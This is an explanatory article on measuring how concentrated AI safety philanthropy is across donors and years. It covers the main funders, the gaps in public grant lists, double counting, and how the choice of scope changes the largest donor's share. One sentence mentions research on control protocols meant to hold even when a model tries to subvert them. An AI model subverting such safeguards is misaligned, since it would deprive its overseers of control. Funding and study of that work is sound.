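# Measuring the Concentration of AI Safety Funding Across Donors and Over Time

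## What is being measured, and who the main funders are

AI safety funding is money for research, policy work or field-building (recruiting and training people) meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It comes from companies, governments, universities and philanthropists. Philanthropic funding has grown very fast. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, and one funder alone gave over $400 million in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in August 2026. A few donors account for most of this giving. Measuring its concentration means calculating each donor's share of the total and how those shares change from year to year.

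The best-known estimate comes from Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, wrote that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Asana. Todd's figure is a largest-donor share, which is the largest donor's giving divided by total giving within a stated scope.

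Todd's original post gives no source, list of grants or year for the figure, so nobody can reproduce it. The post's only footnote is attached to a different sentence and says that Todd does not speak for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, or for its donor Jaan Tallinn. The figure still deserves some weight as an insider's estimate, because Todd had just served as a recommender in that fund's latest grant round and had seen who was short of money and why.

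People have still used it, mostly to make decisions about money or careers. Todd argued that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, so other donors could do unusually well by funding them. Richard Ngo replied under the post that it had convinced him to sell an extra $200,000 of his OpenAI shares so he could give the money away quickly. A participant in the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* applied similar reasoning to careers, saying that someone who learns Good Ventures will not fund a niche might leave direct work in it and earn money to donate instead.

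Grantees also care about concentration. Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, reported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. It also described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, without a number, and offered this as a reason for new donors to join. Both Todd and Coefficient Giving were recruiting donors when they wrote, and a high figure helps that case. This makes the missing arithmetic more of a problem, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

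### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving sorts its AI safety grants under three aims, which are a fair guide to the field. Some grants fund work to find out what AI systems can do, such as Cybench, a test of hacking ability from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI. Others fund safeguards. Redwood Research designs safety protocols meant to hold even when a model tries to subvert them, and the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security have studied controls built into chips and ways to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The rest fund training for people entering the field. MATS runs a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses that more than 4,500 people have taken.

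80,000 Hours reports that most of the organisations on its job board rely largely on grants, as it does itself, with Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, describes a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood over two.

### Donors, grantmakers and intermediaries

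For measuring concentration, a donor is the person, family or organization whose wealth pays for a grant. A grantmaker decides where the money goes, whether or not the money is its own. An intermediary receives a grant and divides it into smaller grants to recipients it chooses, which is called regranting.

For example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, received a two-year grant of $6.65 million in April 2025 for events and field-building. The money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who give through Good Ventures, which lists the grant in its public records as *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, so it relies on others to find and evaluate grantees. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended this grant. Moskovitz and Tuna are the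 donors, Coefficient Giving is the grantmaker and FAR.AI is the recipient.

FAR.AI is also an intermediary. In June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's entry *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $12 million for FAR.AI to give away. FAR.AI's staff consider researchers nominated by trusted experts, and its *Grantmaking* page names Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich and Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara among the recipients. Tramèr could truthfully list FAR.AI as his funder, but the original donor is at least two steps further back, so a count that stopped at FAR.AI would wrongly include it as an additional donor.

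Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are closely linked but separate. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which she and Moskovitz co-founded, but the two donors can overrule it. In mid-2024 they withdrew from a handful of smaller causes that made up less than 5% of their annual grantmaking, according to the forum post *An update from Good Ventures*. Coefficient Giving also has other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), they accounted for over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 across all causes, including AI.

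Funding decisions may also be more concentrated than the funding itself. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, and that most of it is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. If he is right, the number of donors could rise substantially while roughly the same people kept choosing the grantees.

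### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles most AI safety funders. Staff at Manifund, an open grants platform, keep it up to date for applicants and donors. The eight funders below differ in size and in whose money they handle, and the second difference matters more for measuring concentration.

| Funder | Whose money | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's, with a growing part from others | The largest AI safety grantmaker; AI is one of about a dozen causes |
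| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn's, a co-founder of Skype; since 2026 also Moskovitz's | Runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders propose the grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | That of the wealthy donors it advises | Recommends grants to those donors and runs some pooled funds |
| Macroscopic (formerly Polaris Ventures) | Seeks no outside donations | Swiss nonprofit working on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, and on animal welfare |
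| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors' | Fills urgent gaps quickly; JueYan Zhang, formerly of BlackRock, founded it in 2023 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Many donors', including members of the public | Made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017; closed in August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's | Funds academic science, including some AI safety research |
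| OpenAI Foundation | Its own, from a large stake in OpenAI | Funds "AI resilience" among other programmes; made no AI safety grants in 2025 |

Schmidt Sciences is simple to count because it spends its founders' money and chooses the recipients itself. Longview is harder because it moves most of its money by recommending grants to the donors it advises. Its yearly total is therefore largely other people's giving, and adding it to those donors' own totals counts the same dollars twice. Manifund warns of such double counting in its own table, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which now makes grants itself, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that money would count as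 AI safety under other definitions.

### Four choices behind one percentage

Todd's figure of "over half" depends on which grants he counted, from which year, which donors he attributed them to, and what total he divided by. His post specifies only some of these choices.

Coefficient Giving has published two figures for its 2024 AI safety grants. The CEO's letter gives $46 million for technical AI safety. The September 2026 post gives $168 million, more than three and a half times as much, for technical safety, security and field-building together. Both are correct, because they cover different categories of work. A search by category can also easily miss a relevant grant. Open Philanthropy filed its $6.65 million grant to FAR.AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search for grants filed under AI risk would not find it. A narrower definition reduces both total funding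 and the amount from the largest donor, so that donor's share could rise or fall.

The choice of year matters because funding is growing and arrives in large, irregular grants. That FAR.AI grant covers two years, so counting it when Open Philanthropy approved it puts $6.65 million in 2025, while spreading it evenly puts about $3.3 million in each twelve months. Timing matters most for the largest grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is nearly as much as the $168 million it committed in all of 2024. Todd wrote in the present tense and named no period. 80,000 Hours, citing another estimate, says that Coefficient Giving made up "well over 50%" of funding "through 2024", which reads as a running total over many years, so the two statements may well measure different things.

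They also name different parties. Todd's original sentence is about Good Ventures, a donor, whereas the 80,000 Hours guide is about Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. When 80,000 Hours republished Todd's post, the sentence added "via Open Philanthropy" after Good Ventures. That is the usual route, but Moskovitz's money now reaches AI safety groups by others as well. In SFF's main round of 2026, Tallinn is paying for $34.10 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. Counting by grantmaker attributes the whole round to SFF, while counting by donor attributes 46% of it to Moskovitz, who was already the field's largest donor. Coefficient Giving's totals, by contrast, include other people's money, so reading them as Good Ventures' giving attributes too much to Good Ventures.

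Todd stated that his total covers only philanthropic money, not government or industry funding. Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. The best guess from 80,000 Hours for all philanthropic AI safety funding up to mid-2026 was "under $5 billion", and private grants do not appear in public lists, though the guide's author thinks they are a small part. Todd also wrote that single organisations often get 80% of their funding from one donor, but that is a share of a grantee's budget and needs separate treatment.

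Coefficient Giving's own numbers appear to conflict with Todd's claim, though the comparison is rough. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives an AI safety total of $450–750 million. The $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 would be 22–37% of that total, well short of half. Perhaps the factor of 20 is very loose, or the total behind it includes kinds of work that Todd would have left out. The $168 million may also be too low, because Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy work, which its description of that sum does not mention. To pass half of even the lower total, it would have needed more than $225 million in 2024, at least $57 million above the figure it gives.

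## Finding the grant records and knowing what they leave out

No official register of AI safety grants exists, so anyone checking a figure like Todd's has to build the total from lists that funders choose to publish, legally required tax filings, and announcements by grant recipients. Coefficient Giving's lists come first because an error there changes the answer more than an error anywhere else.

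### Coefficient Giving's grants lists

Coefficient Giving publishes a separate grant list for each of its funds. The two most relevant lists here are those of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, with 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, with 43 worth $85.0 million. Most older grants also had a page with a short description, such as the one for the $212,510 that Open Philanthropy recommended over two years for a website on AI risk scenarios. These descriptions stopped in mid-2025, so researchers often have to find the purpose and duration of newer grants elsewhere.

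According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists hold the "vast majority" of grants. Staff leave some out because publicity could endanger the grantee or spoil the work, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Entries usually appear within a few months, and Coefficient Giving asks grantees in its *Public Frequently Asked Questions* not to talk publicly about a grant until it has been paid. Some entries combine several similar grants, so the number of entries understates the number of grants.

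"Vast majority" may well be right as a count of grants over the organisation's whole history, but it is wrong for the money in 2026. Resolution announced its $160 million grant in July, and the lists still didn't include it on 1 November. Manifund found that they also omitted the grant of over $70 million to Redwood and $10 million for an AI safety institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three grants total more than $240 million, about as much as the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list for 2026 showed by mid-October ($240.6 million across 75 grants). In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, yet both lists together showed only $286.9 million for the year so far. Most of the gap is probably due to delay rather than secrecy, since Coefficient Giving has named all three grants in public.

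Manifund also suspects a shortfall for 2025, because Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to those three kinds of work, while the grants listed under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund total only $324.3 million. This evidence is weaker because some field-building grants may well be listed under the GCR Opportunities Fund, and the two lists together total $409.3 million, more than the reported commitment.

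The totals for past years can also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total in the downloadable grant list fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

When a grant is missing from the list, the recipient sometimes publishes more detail about it than the list would have given. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, so recording the grant as a single sum of $160 million includes money that Resolution may never receive. The announcement also says that Resolution will regrant a small part of the base and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

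### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation pages

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a table for each grant round. Each row in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the funder, the organisation, the amount, the purpose and the "receiving charity". The receiving charity can differ from the organisation because many projects have no legal existence of their own and use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts and administers money for them. Ashgro, Inc. is the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp, Catalyze Impact and several other projects in the 2025 round, so Ashgro's name would appear in a tax filing instead of theirs.

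The amounts are recommendations, and SFF is unusually open on the page about how they differ from payments. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, of which $9.71 million (28%) was matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Another $6.15 million had already gone out as speculation grants, quick awards that SFF makes before a round finishes. Some of these were larger than the final recommendation. For example, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when SFF settled on a recommendation of $289,000. Including such excesses, SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million. Adding a separate list of speculation grants to the table would count over $6 million twice.

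The table lists "most" of the recommendations, and SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete all of them. The total for the 2026 main round has already fallen from $64.58 million at its announcement to $63.13 million. In October 2026 SFF withdrew one recommendation after it had already paid the recipient a speculation grant. The recipient no longer appears among the recommendations, so the current table omits that payment.

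Two other SFF pages can lead to overcounting. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists amounts beyond what Tallinn agreed to fund. These are suggestions to other donors, so a total of grants should exclude them. SFF's page for an earlier round includes money that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended, some of which overlapped with speculation grants. Adding a Lightspeed list would count that money twice.

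### The EA Funds database and Manifund's ledger

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, at first explained its grants in long public reports. In *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*, calebp (2022) wrote that these were excellent but slow and took up grantmakers' time. In October 2022 EA Funds launched a searchable database to publish grants more quickly, though it still produced occasional reports, the latest covering May 2023 to March 2024. Each entry gives the fund, the grantee, the amount and a project summary. EA Funds' *Grants Database* held 1,591 grants for 2017 to 2025 across all its funds, including those for animal welfare and global health, and anyone can download them all as a spreadsheet.

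The EA Funds database contains only public grants, but outsiders can measure what it omits because EA Funds also publishes a chart of total payouts. The database lists 700 Long-Term Future Fund grants worth $30.6 million, while the chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The database therefore omits 15% of the grants and 14% of the money, and the omitted grants are about as large on average as the listed ones. Both sources show 20 grants totaling $1,156,340 for 2025, so the omitted grants are from other years.

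Privacy accounts for part of the missing $4.9 million. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, a payout report covering January 2022 to April 2023, that 52 grantees had asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Those grants totaled $1.41 million, or 12% of what the fund paid out. If none of the 52 appear in the database, they explain over a quarter of the gap. The report gives three totals: $12.6 million in its heading, $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid. At least one grant, $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner, had been approved but not paid when the report came out.

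EA Funds plans to keep the replacement fund's private grants out of the database but include them in the totals of its quarterly reports. This will work better for measuring concentration, which requires the amount and the donor but usually not the grantee's name.

Manifund's own ledger is the most open of these sources. *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million by 22 regrantors, people to whom Manifund has given a budget. It includes grants as small as $50. Each row lists the month, regrantor, project and amount, often with the regrantor's reasons. The ledger does not link the grants to the donors who supplied the budgets. It also includes projects outside AI safety, such as a pilot experiment on needing less sleep.

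Even with a complete ledger, a researcher has to choose which total to use. In an early tally, Manifund reported that donors had deposited $2.22 million, $2.06 million had gone to projects and users had withdrawn $1.62 million, and any of these figures could be counted as "money given through Manifund".

### Tax filings and charity accounts

Funders choose whether to publish lists of their grants, but US nonprofits must file a return every year. A private foundation files Form 990-PF, which lists every grant it paid. A public charity files Form 990, which names US organisations that received more than $5,000 but reports grants to individuals only as totals. The public copy of a charity's return can omit its donors' names. With extensions, a nonprofit can file nearly eleven months after its financial year ends. But filings record cash paid, so they are a useful check on lists of promised grants.

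Tax data can leave out much of the detail in a funder's grant records, as Manifund's case shows. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a profile drawn from tax data under Manifund's legal name, lists 24 grants worth $1.6 million for 2024. Manifund's public ledger lists 146 grants from regrantors alone in the budget cycle that began in spring 2025. The two counts cover different periods, so they don't measure the gap exactly. Many of Manifund's grants are small or go to individuals, which may help explain it. Grantable also labels the return a 990-PF, the form for private foundations, while Manifund describes itself as a public charity, so it's worth checking the filing before using Grantable's numbers.

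Wealthy donors can avoid disclosing their grants in public filings by giving through limited liability companies and donor-advised funds. Inside Philanthropy adds this caveat about Steve and Connie Ballmer and MacKenzie Scott, who have excellent grants databases but give in these ways. A limited liability company files no public list of its gifts. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which reports the grants as its own without naming the person who suggested them. Outsiders therefore can't check these donors' databases against a public filing.

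UK charities send accounts to the Charity Commission within ten months of the end of their financial year. The accounts usually name the larger institutional grants and little else. Even less is available for some funders, such as the Astralis Foundation, a UK not-for-profit that pools money from more than a dozen donors. Its website gives no totals, and Manifund's figures for it (over $60 million "mobilized" in 2026, about $100 million planned) come from an archived job advertisement.

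### Compilations

Several people have already merged these records, and their work is a good starting point but not completely reliable. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website is the oldest of the large merged datasets. According to Longterm Wiki, it covers $72.8 billion from more than 75 donors between 1969 and 2023, so the vast majority of it has nothing to do with AI. It is most useful for the earlier years. At Naik's request, Manifund warns users that the data is preliminary and that nobody has completely vetted it.

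*EA Grants Database*, which launched in February 2026, uses a script to copy funders' lists. Early users noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September and that its smallest "grants" looked like errors in reading the source pages. Its creator fixed both problems. Sorting any scraped dataset by date and then by amount takes a minute and catches mistakes like these.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has one row per funder, with a total for 2025, an expected total for 2026 and footnotes giving the source of each number. The footnotes are the most useful part because some totals come from published lists and others from a job advertisement or a private conversation. Manifund also built Trace, a database of individual grants drawn from funders' lists, tax filings, recipients' announcements and Naik's data. Its code is public. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database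 covered $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders when it launched in August 2026. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion in over 4,900 grants.

The added records average roughly $1.75 million each, compared with about $620,000 for the original records, and many may be old grants that Manifund had only just found. A share computed from Trace in August could therefore differ from one computed in November even if no donor changed its behaviour. Manifund also uses AI for most of the sorting by cause and acknowledges that the tags may be wrong.

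Trace fills some gaps with labeled estimates. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly figures, so Trace estimates that it gave $15.0 million in 2025 and $47 million in all. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million. That is close to the $4.5 million that the fund passed through its Manifund account in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that outsiders can see little of the fund's giving beyond that account. The Bulletin also reports about $15 million for 2025, but this does not independently confirm Trace's estimate because Manifund produced both numbers.

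### How gaps distort the largest donor's share

The table compares what five funders have given or announced with what an outsider can find in an itemised list. The figures come from Manifund, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder and period | Total from another source | In an itemised list |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, all years | $35.5 million | $30.6 million (86%) |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants, all years | $3.5 million | $2.1 million (60%) |
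| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, all years | $47 million (estimate) | about $4 million (9%) |
| Coefficient Giving, the three large grants above | over $240 million | none |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience grants | over $130 million | none |

Missing records would do no harm to a share if every funder's were missing in the same proportion. Suppose the largest donor's true share is *s*, public records capture a fraction *a* of its giving, and they capture a fraction *b* of everyone else's. The measured share is then

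*as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)).

If the records cover the same percentage of the largest donor's money as of everyone else's, the measured share equals the true share, even when the records are poor. If the largest donor publishes its grants more fully than the others do, its measured share is too high. For example, suppose the largest donor's true share is 50%. If the records cover 95% of its money and 60% of the rest, its measured share is 61%. If the two coverage rates are swapped, its measured share is 39%.

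Both errors are easy to make with real figures. The Bulletin's totals for 2025 add up to about $566 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%. Longview, Macroscopic and the Tactical Opportunities Fund account for another $105 million, but none of their three figures comes from a published list of grants. Counting only figures backed by such a list would exclude all three and raise Coefficient Giving's share to 89%.

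For 2026, the error is in the opposite direction. The Bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and about $850 million from the other funders, a 54% share for Coefficient Giving. Using the $286.9 million on its lists in mid-October instead lowers the share to 25%, though some of the difference is grants it had yet to make. None of these four percentages is a good estimate of concentration, since the rows overlap, describe grantmakers rather than original donors, and include some grants for other risks. But the choice of records changed the share by 17 percentage points in one year and 29 in the other.

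Gaps in grant records can also create a false trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) merged four grants databases and some summary figures to chart giving linked to effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety donors come. The first version showed a steady decline after 2022. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's list might omit as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that funders such as Longview and Founders Pledge were missing. With those figures added, the decline disappeared and the author withdrew the conclusion.

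For pooled funds, the total is public but the split between donors is not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has brought together £27 million for its Alignment Project from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, with no published amount for each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four AI companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn as supporters of the fund, which totals over $10 million. Tallinn's contribution may also appear in his own list of donations.

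### What surveys can add

When funders don't publish lists of their grants, researchers can ask them directly. The closest thing to a survey of funders is a memo in which Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers compared 2023 with 2024. According to a reader of *Historical EA funding data*, they included figures for Founders Pledge, Longview, Macroscopic and many smaller organisations, and found that total funding had risen. The memo covers all causes, so it can't show what share went to AI safety, but it suggests that at least some funders without public lists will disclose an annual total. Manifund similarly got its 2026 figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund through private communication.

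A survey of grantees would cover donors who publish nothing and answer no questionnaires. One reader under the same post argued for adding up what charities receive, because so many funders of the same causes are on no list. Someone who had written earlier versions of that analysis replied that getting data from nearly all the relevant charities was much harder than expected, and that the people he approached were lukewarm. A grantee survey would also tend to miss anyone who had asked for privacy, unless it promised to publish only totals. Organisations' own accounts are a partial substitute.

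### Merging the records

Someone who wants to build a dataset from all this could proceed as follows.

1. Save a dated copy of every source. Entries move, and whole pages vanish. Longview's hiring page, with its target of moving $200 million in 2026, is gone, and Lightcone Commons, a new grants platform, has removed most of the amounts that its funders had tentatively offered.

2. Give each award one row, with separate columns for the donor, the grantmaker, the project, the charity that legally receives the money, the original currency, the dates and the status (recommended, conditional or paid). Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* shows why currency matters. Open Philanthropy's grant was £845,790, which it converted to $1,037,061, and the headline figure is $1M. Someone matching on exact dollar amounts could take these for different grants.

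3. Rank the sources. For a promised sum, use the funder's list or announcement first, then the recipient's statement, then a compilation. For cash paid, prefer the tax filing. A compilation that copied the funder's list is the same evidence a second time.

4. Look for duplicates across sources by recipient, funder, approximate amount and date, and check each candidate by hand. Do not delete rows within one ledger just because they look identical. In June 2025 Manifund's ledger has two $5,000 grants from Ryan Kidd to the same Apart Research project, and the project's summary confirms that Kidd gave $10,000. Large grants need the same care: Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports $36 million for Redwood in November 2025, which is separate from the later grant of over $70 million.

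5. When a source gives only a total, subtract the grants already in the dataset and enter the remainder as one row. FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from several funders, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026) copies a Coefficient Giving entry for $28.7 million that September, SFF recommended $919,000, and the April grant for events and field-building was $6.65 million. Those already come to $36.2 million, so the announcement probably adds little or nothing.

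6. Mark grants from one funder to another and keep them in the file. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million to BlueDot in 2025 is one of these, and deleting it too early would make it impossible to trace the money later.

7. Compute the share with and without the estimated rows, and then test it against money that nobody has recorded. If the largest donor gave *L* out of a recorded total *T*, and another *M* is missing, its true share lies between *L*/(*T* + *M*) and (*L* + *M*)/(*T* + *M*). On the Bulletin's 2025 figures, a missing $50 million would put Coefficient Giving somewhere between 66% and 75%.

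## Deciding which grants count as AI safety

Once the records are merged, someone has to decide which grants count as AI safety. This can change the largest donor's share more than the choice of index does, because an index only summarises the shares that the decision has already fixed. For example, published figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million, and each is reasonable for the grants it covers.

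### One funder, one year

The lowest figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, for which Tom Barnes spent a few hours on Open Philanthropy's public list of grants in autumn 2024. Barnes kept the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed the policy grants, and sorted the rest by type of research, mostly from their names alone. That left $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The total was bound to be low because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website.

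Staff have given three higher figures for technical work in 2024. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the technical AI safety team, which Mendel had joined as a grantmaker, made $40 million in grants that year. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), by the chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts technical research commitments at roughly $50 million "all in". A year later, his annual letter for Coefficient Giving gave $46 million. "All in" may mean that Berger included technical grants made by other teams, which would explain why his first figure is higher than Mendel's, but no published list shows whether he did. The letter's figure is the best for comparing years because the letter also gives a comparable total for 2025, $157 million.

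Barnes's and Berger's figures suggest that most of the money missing from Barnes's count was for technical work other than evaluations. Barnes found about $19 million for evaluations and $9 million for other technical work. Berger reported about $25 million for benchmarks, leaving about $25 million for the rest. About three-quarters of the evaluation money was on the list by autumn, compared with little more than a third of the other technical money. This undermines Barnes's most striking finding, that technical funding excluding evaluations had fallen 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The fall was nearer 60% on Berger's rounded numbers.

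Stephen McAleese later made a broader count for the January 2025 update of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Using the funders' grant data, he estimated Open Philanthropy's 2024 total at $63.6 million. He counts work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on jobs. In his chart of yearly totals, he also subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. He describes governance as a non-technical area of AI safety, so his total probably includes the policy grants that Barnes removed. Those grants and the extra months of records could explain most of the difference between the two totals.

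Subtracting the letter's $46 million from the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 leaves $122 million for security and field-building. Narrow security work, such as preventing the theft of model weights, was probably the smaller part, since Berger wrote that it had lacked a clear internal owner in recent years. But the organisation also uses "AI safety and security" as a name for the whole field, so the $122 million may include some governance grants. It hasn't published an itemised list that would show whether it does.

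The public list also generally left out money that Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures. Berger said those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. Barnes and McAleese therefore counted mostly Good Ventures' money, while Open Philanthropy's own totals may include money from other donors.

| Figure for 2024 | Who gave it, and when | What it covers |
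|---|---|---|
| $28 million | Barnes, autumn 2024 | Listed grants under the AI label, without policy |
| $40 million | Mendel, late 2025 | Grants by the technical AI safety team |
| $46 million | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | All technical AI safety giving |
| About $50 million | Berger, March 2025 | Commitments to technical research projects |
| $63.6 million | McAleese, January 2025 | Listed AI safety grants, probably with policy |
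| $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |

If everyone else's giving in 2024 is held at $47.6 million, the total of McAleese's other rows, Open Philanthropy's share is 37% with Barnes's figure, 49% with the letter's, 57% with McAleese's own and 78% with the $168 million. Only the 57% share uses one person's definition for both Open Philanthropy and the other donors. Even that is not a purely philanthropic share, because the other rows include $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. Without those two, it rises to 70%.

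Which grants are counted also affects the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, while its broader total doubled, from $168 million to $351 million.

### Label, recipient or purpose

Accepting the funder's own label is the quickest way to classify a grant, and anyone can repeat it and get the same answer. But funders design labels around their teams. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* lists a £298,384 grant to a local network of people working on AI safety under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The same label covers £1.88 million for ERA's fellowships on AI risk and $26,675 for a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance. Yet Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps and a fellowship in EU technology policy. A filter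 on the AI label would keep the bootcamps and drop the ERA fellowships, though both train people for the same field.

Classifying grants by the recipient's mission works well for organisations that do one thing. For example, Timaeus, an AI safety research group, received $1.56 million for "operating expenses", a description that doesn't identify the grant as AI safety funding. But the method fails for universities and general think tanks. It also needs up-to-date information, because many past grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have moved mainly into AI in the last year or two. Coders should therefore classify an organisation by its recent work, not its founding mission.

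Purpose is the criterion closest to the definition of AI safety funding, which is about what the money is meant to achieve. A workable test is to count a grant if the funder would not have made it without expecting some effect on serious risks from advanced AI. This test takes longer to apply, and sometimes the grant's description isn't enough. Open Philanthropy recommended $739,866 for Koushik Sen's team at UC Berkeley to develop a software engineering benchmark. A company might pay for the same benchmark to build a better coding assistant. The grant counts because it is part of the funder's wider programme of tests for AI agents. Governments and AI companies use some of these tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or pandemics. Whoever classifies the grant therefore has to read the call for proposals as well as the grant's description.

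Some people doubt that evaluations make AI safer. Barnes worried that they would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. Others argue that test results can persuade companies and governments to pay for safeguards. Measuring funding doesn't require settling this disagreement, since the money was meant to reduce risk either way. But evaluations took about half of the technical funding in 2024, so it's worth also giving the total without them.

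A practical approach is to classify each grant by its purpose where a description exists, by the recipient's recent work where it doesn't, and by the funder's label as a last resort. An added column in the dataset can record which of these was used for each grant.

### Three scopes and the hard cases

It helps to define three scopes before computing anything. The narrow scope covers technical research, including evaluations. The middle one adds security, AI policy and field-building aimed at AI risk. The wide one adds general community-building around catastrophic risks and effective altruism, work on digital minds, and public-interest AI.

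AI policy belongs in the middle scope. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* describes two AI policy grants, totaling $1,167,513, that carry the funder's AI label. Epoch AI is harder to classify because Berger discusses it under governance and policy, but it also builds benchmarks. Its $68 million renewal is large enough to change a narrow total noticeably, so anyone using the narrow scope should either split Epoch's grants or state whether the total includes them.

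For biosecurity, a sensible rule is to count a grant when AI is the source of the danger and exclude it when AI is only a tool. The AI Safety Fund gave the California Institute of Technology a grant that the Frontier Model Forum lists as "AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats". The grant would count as AI safety under the funder's label. Judging by the title alone, the project seems to use AI as a tool, so a coder applying the rule would need to find out whether it targets threats that people might design with AI.

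Coefficient Giving counts its biosecurity programme separately, at $30 million for 2024, $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for the first part of 2026. Including biosecurity would raise its 2025 AI total from $351 million to $416 million, and would require finding every other biosecurity donor. All three scopes therefore leave out standalone biosecurity.

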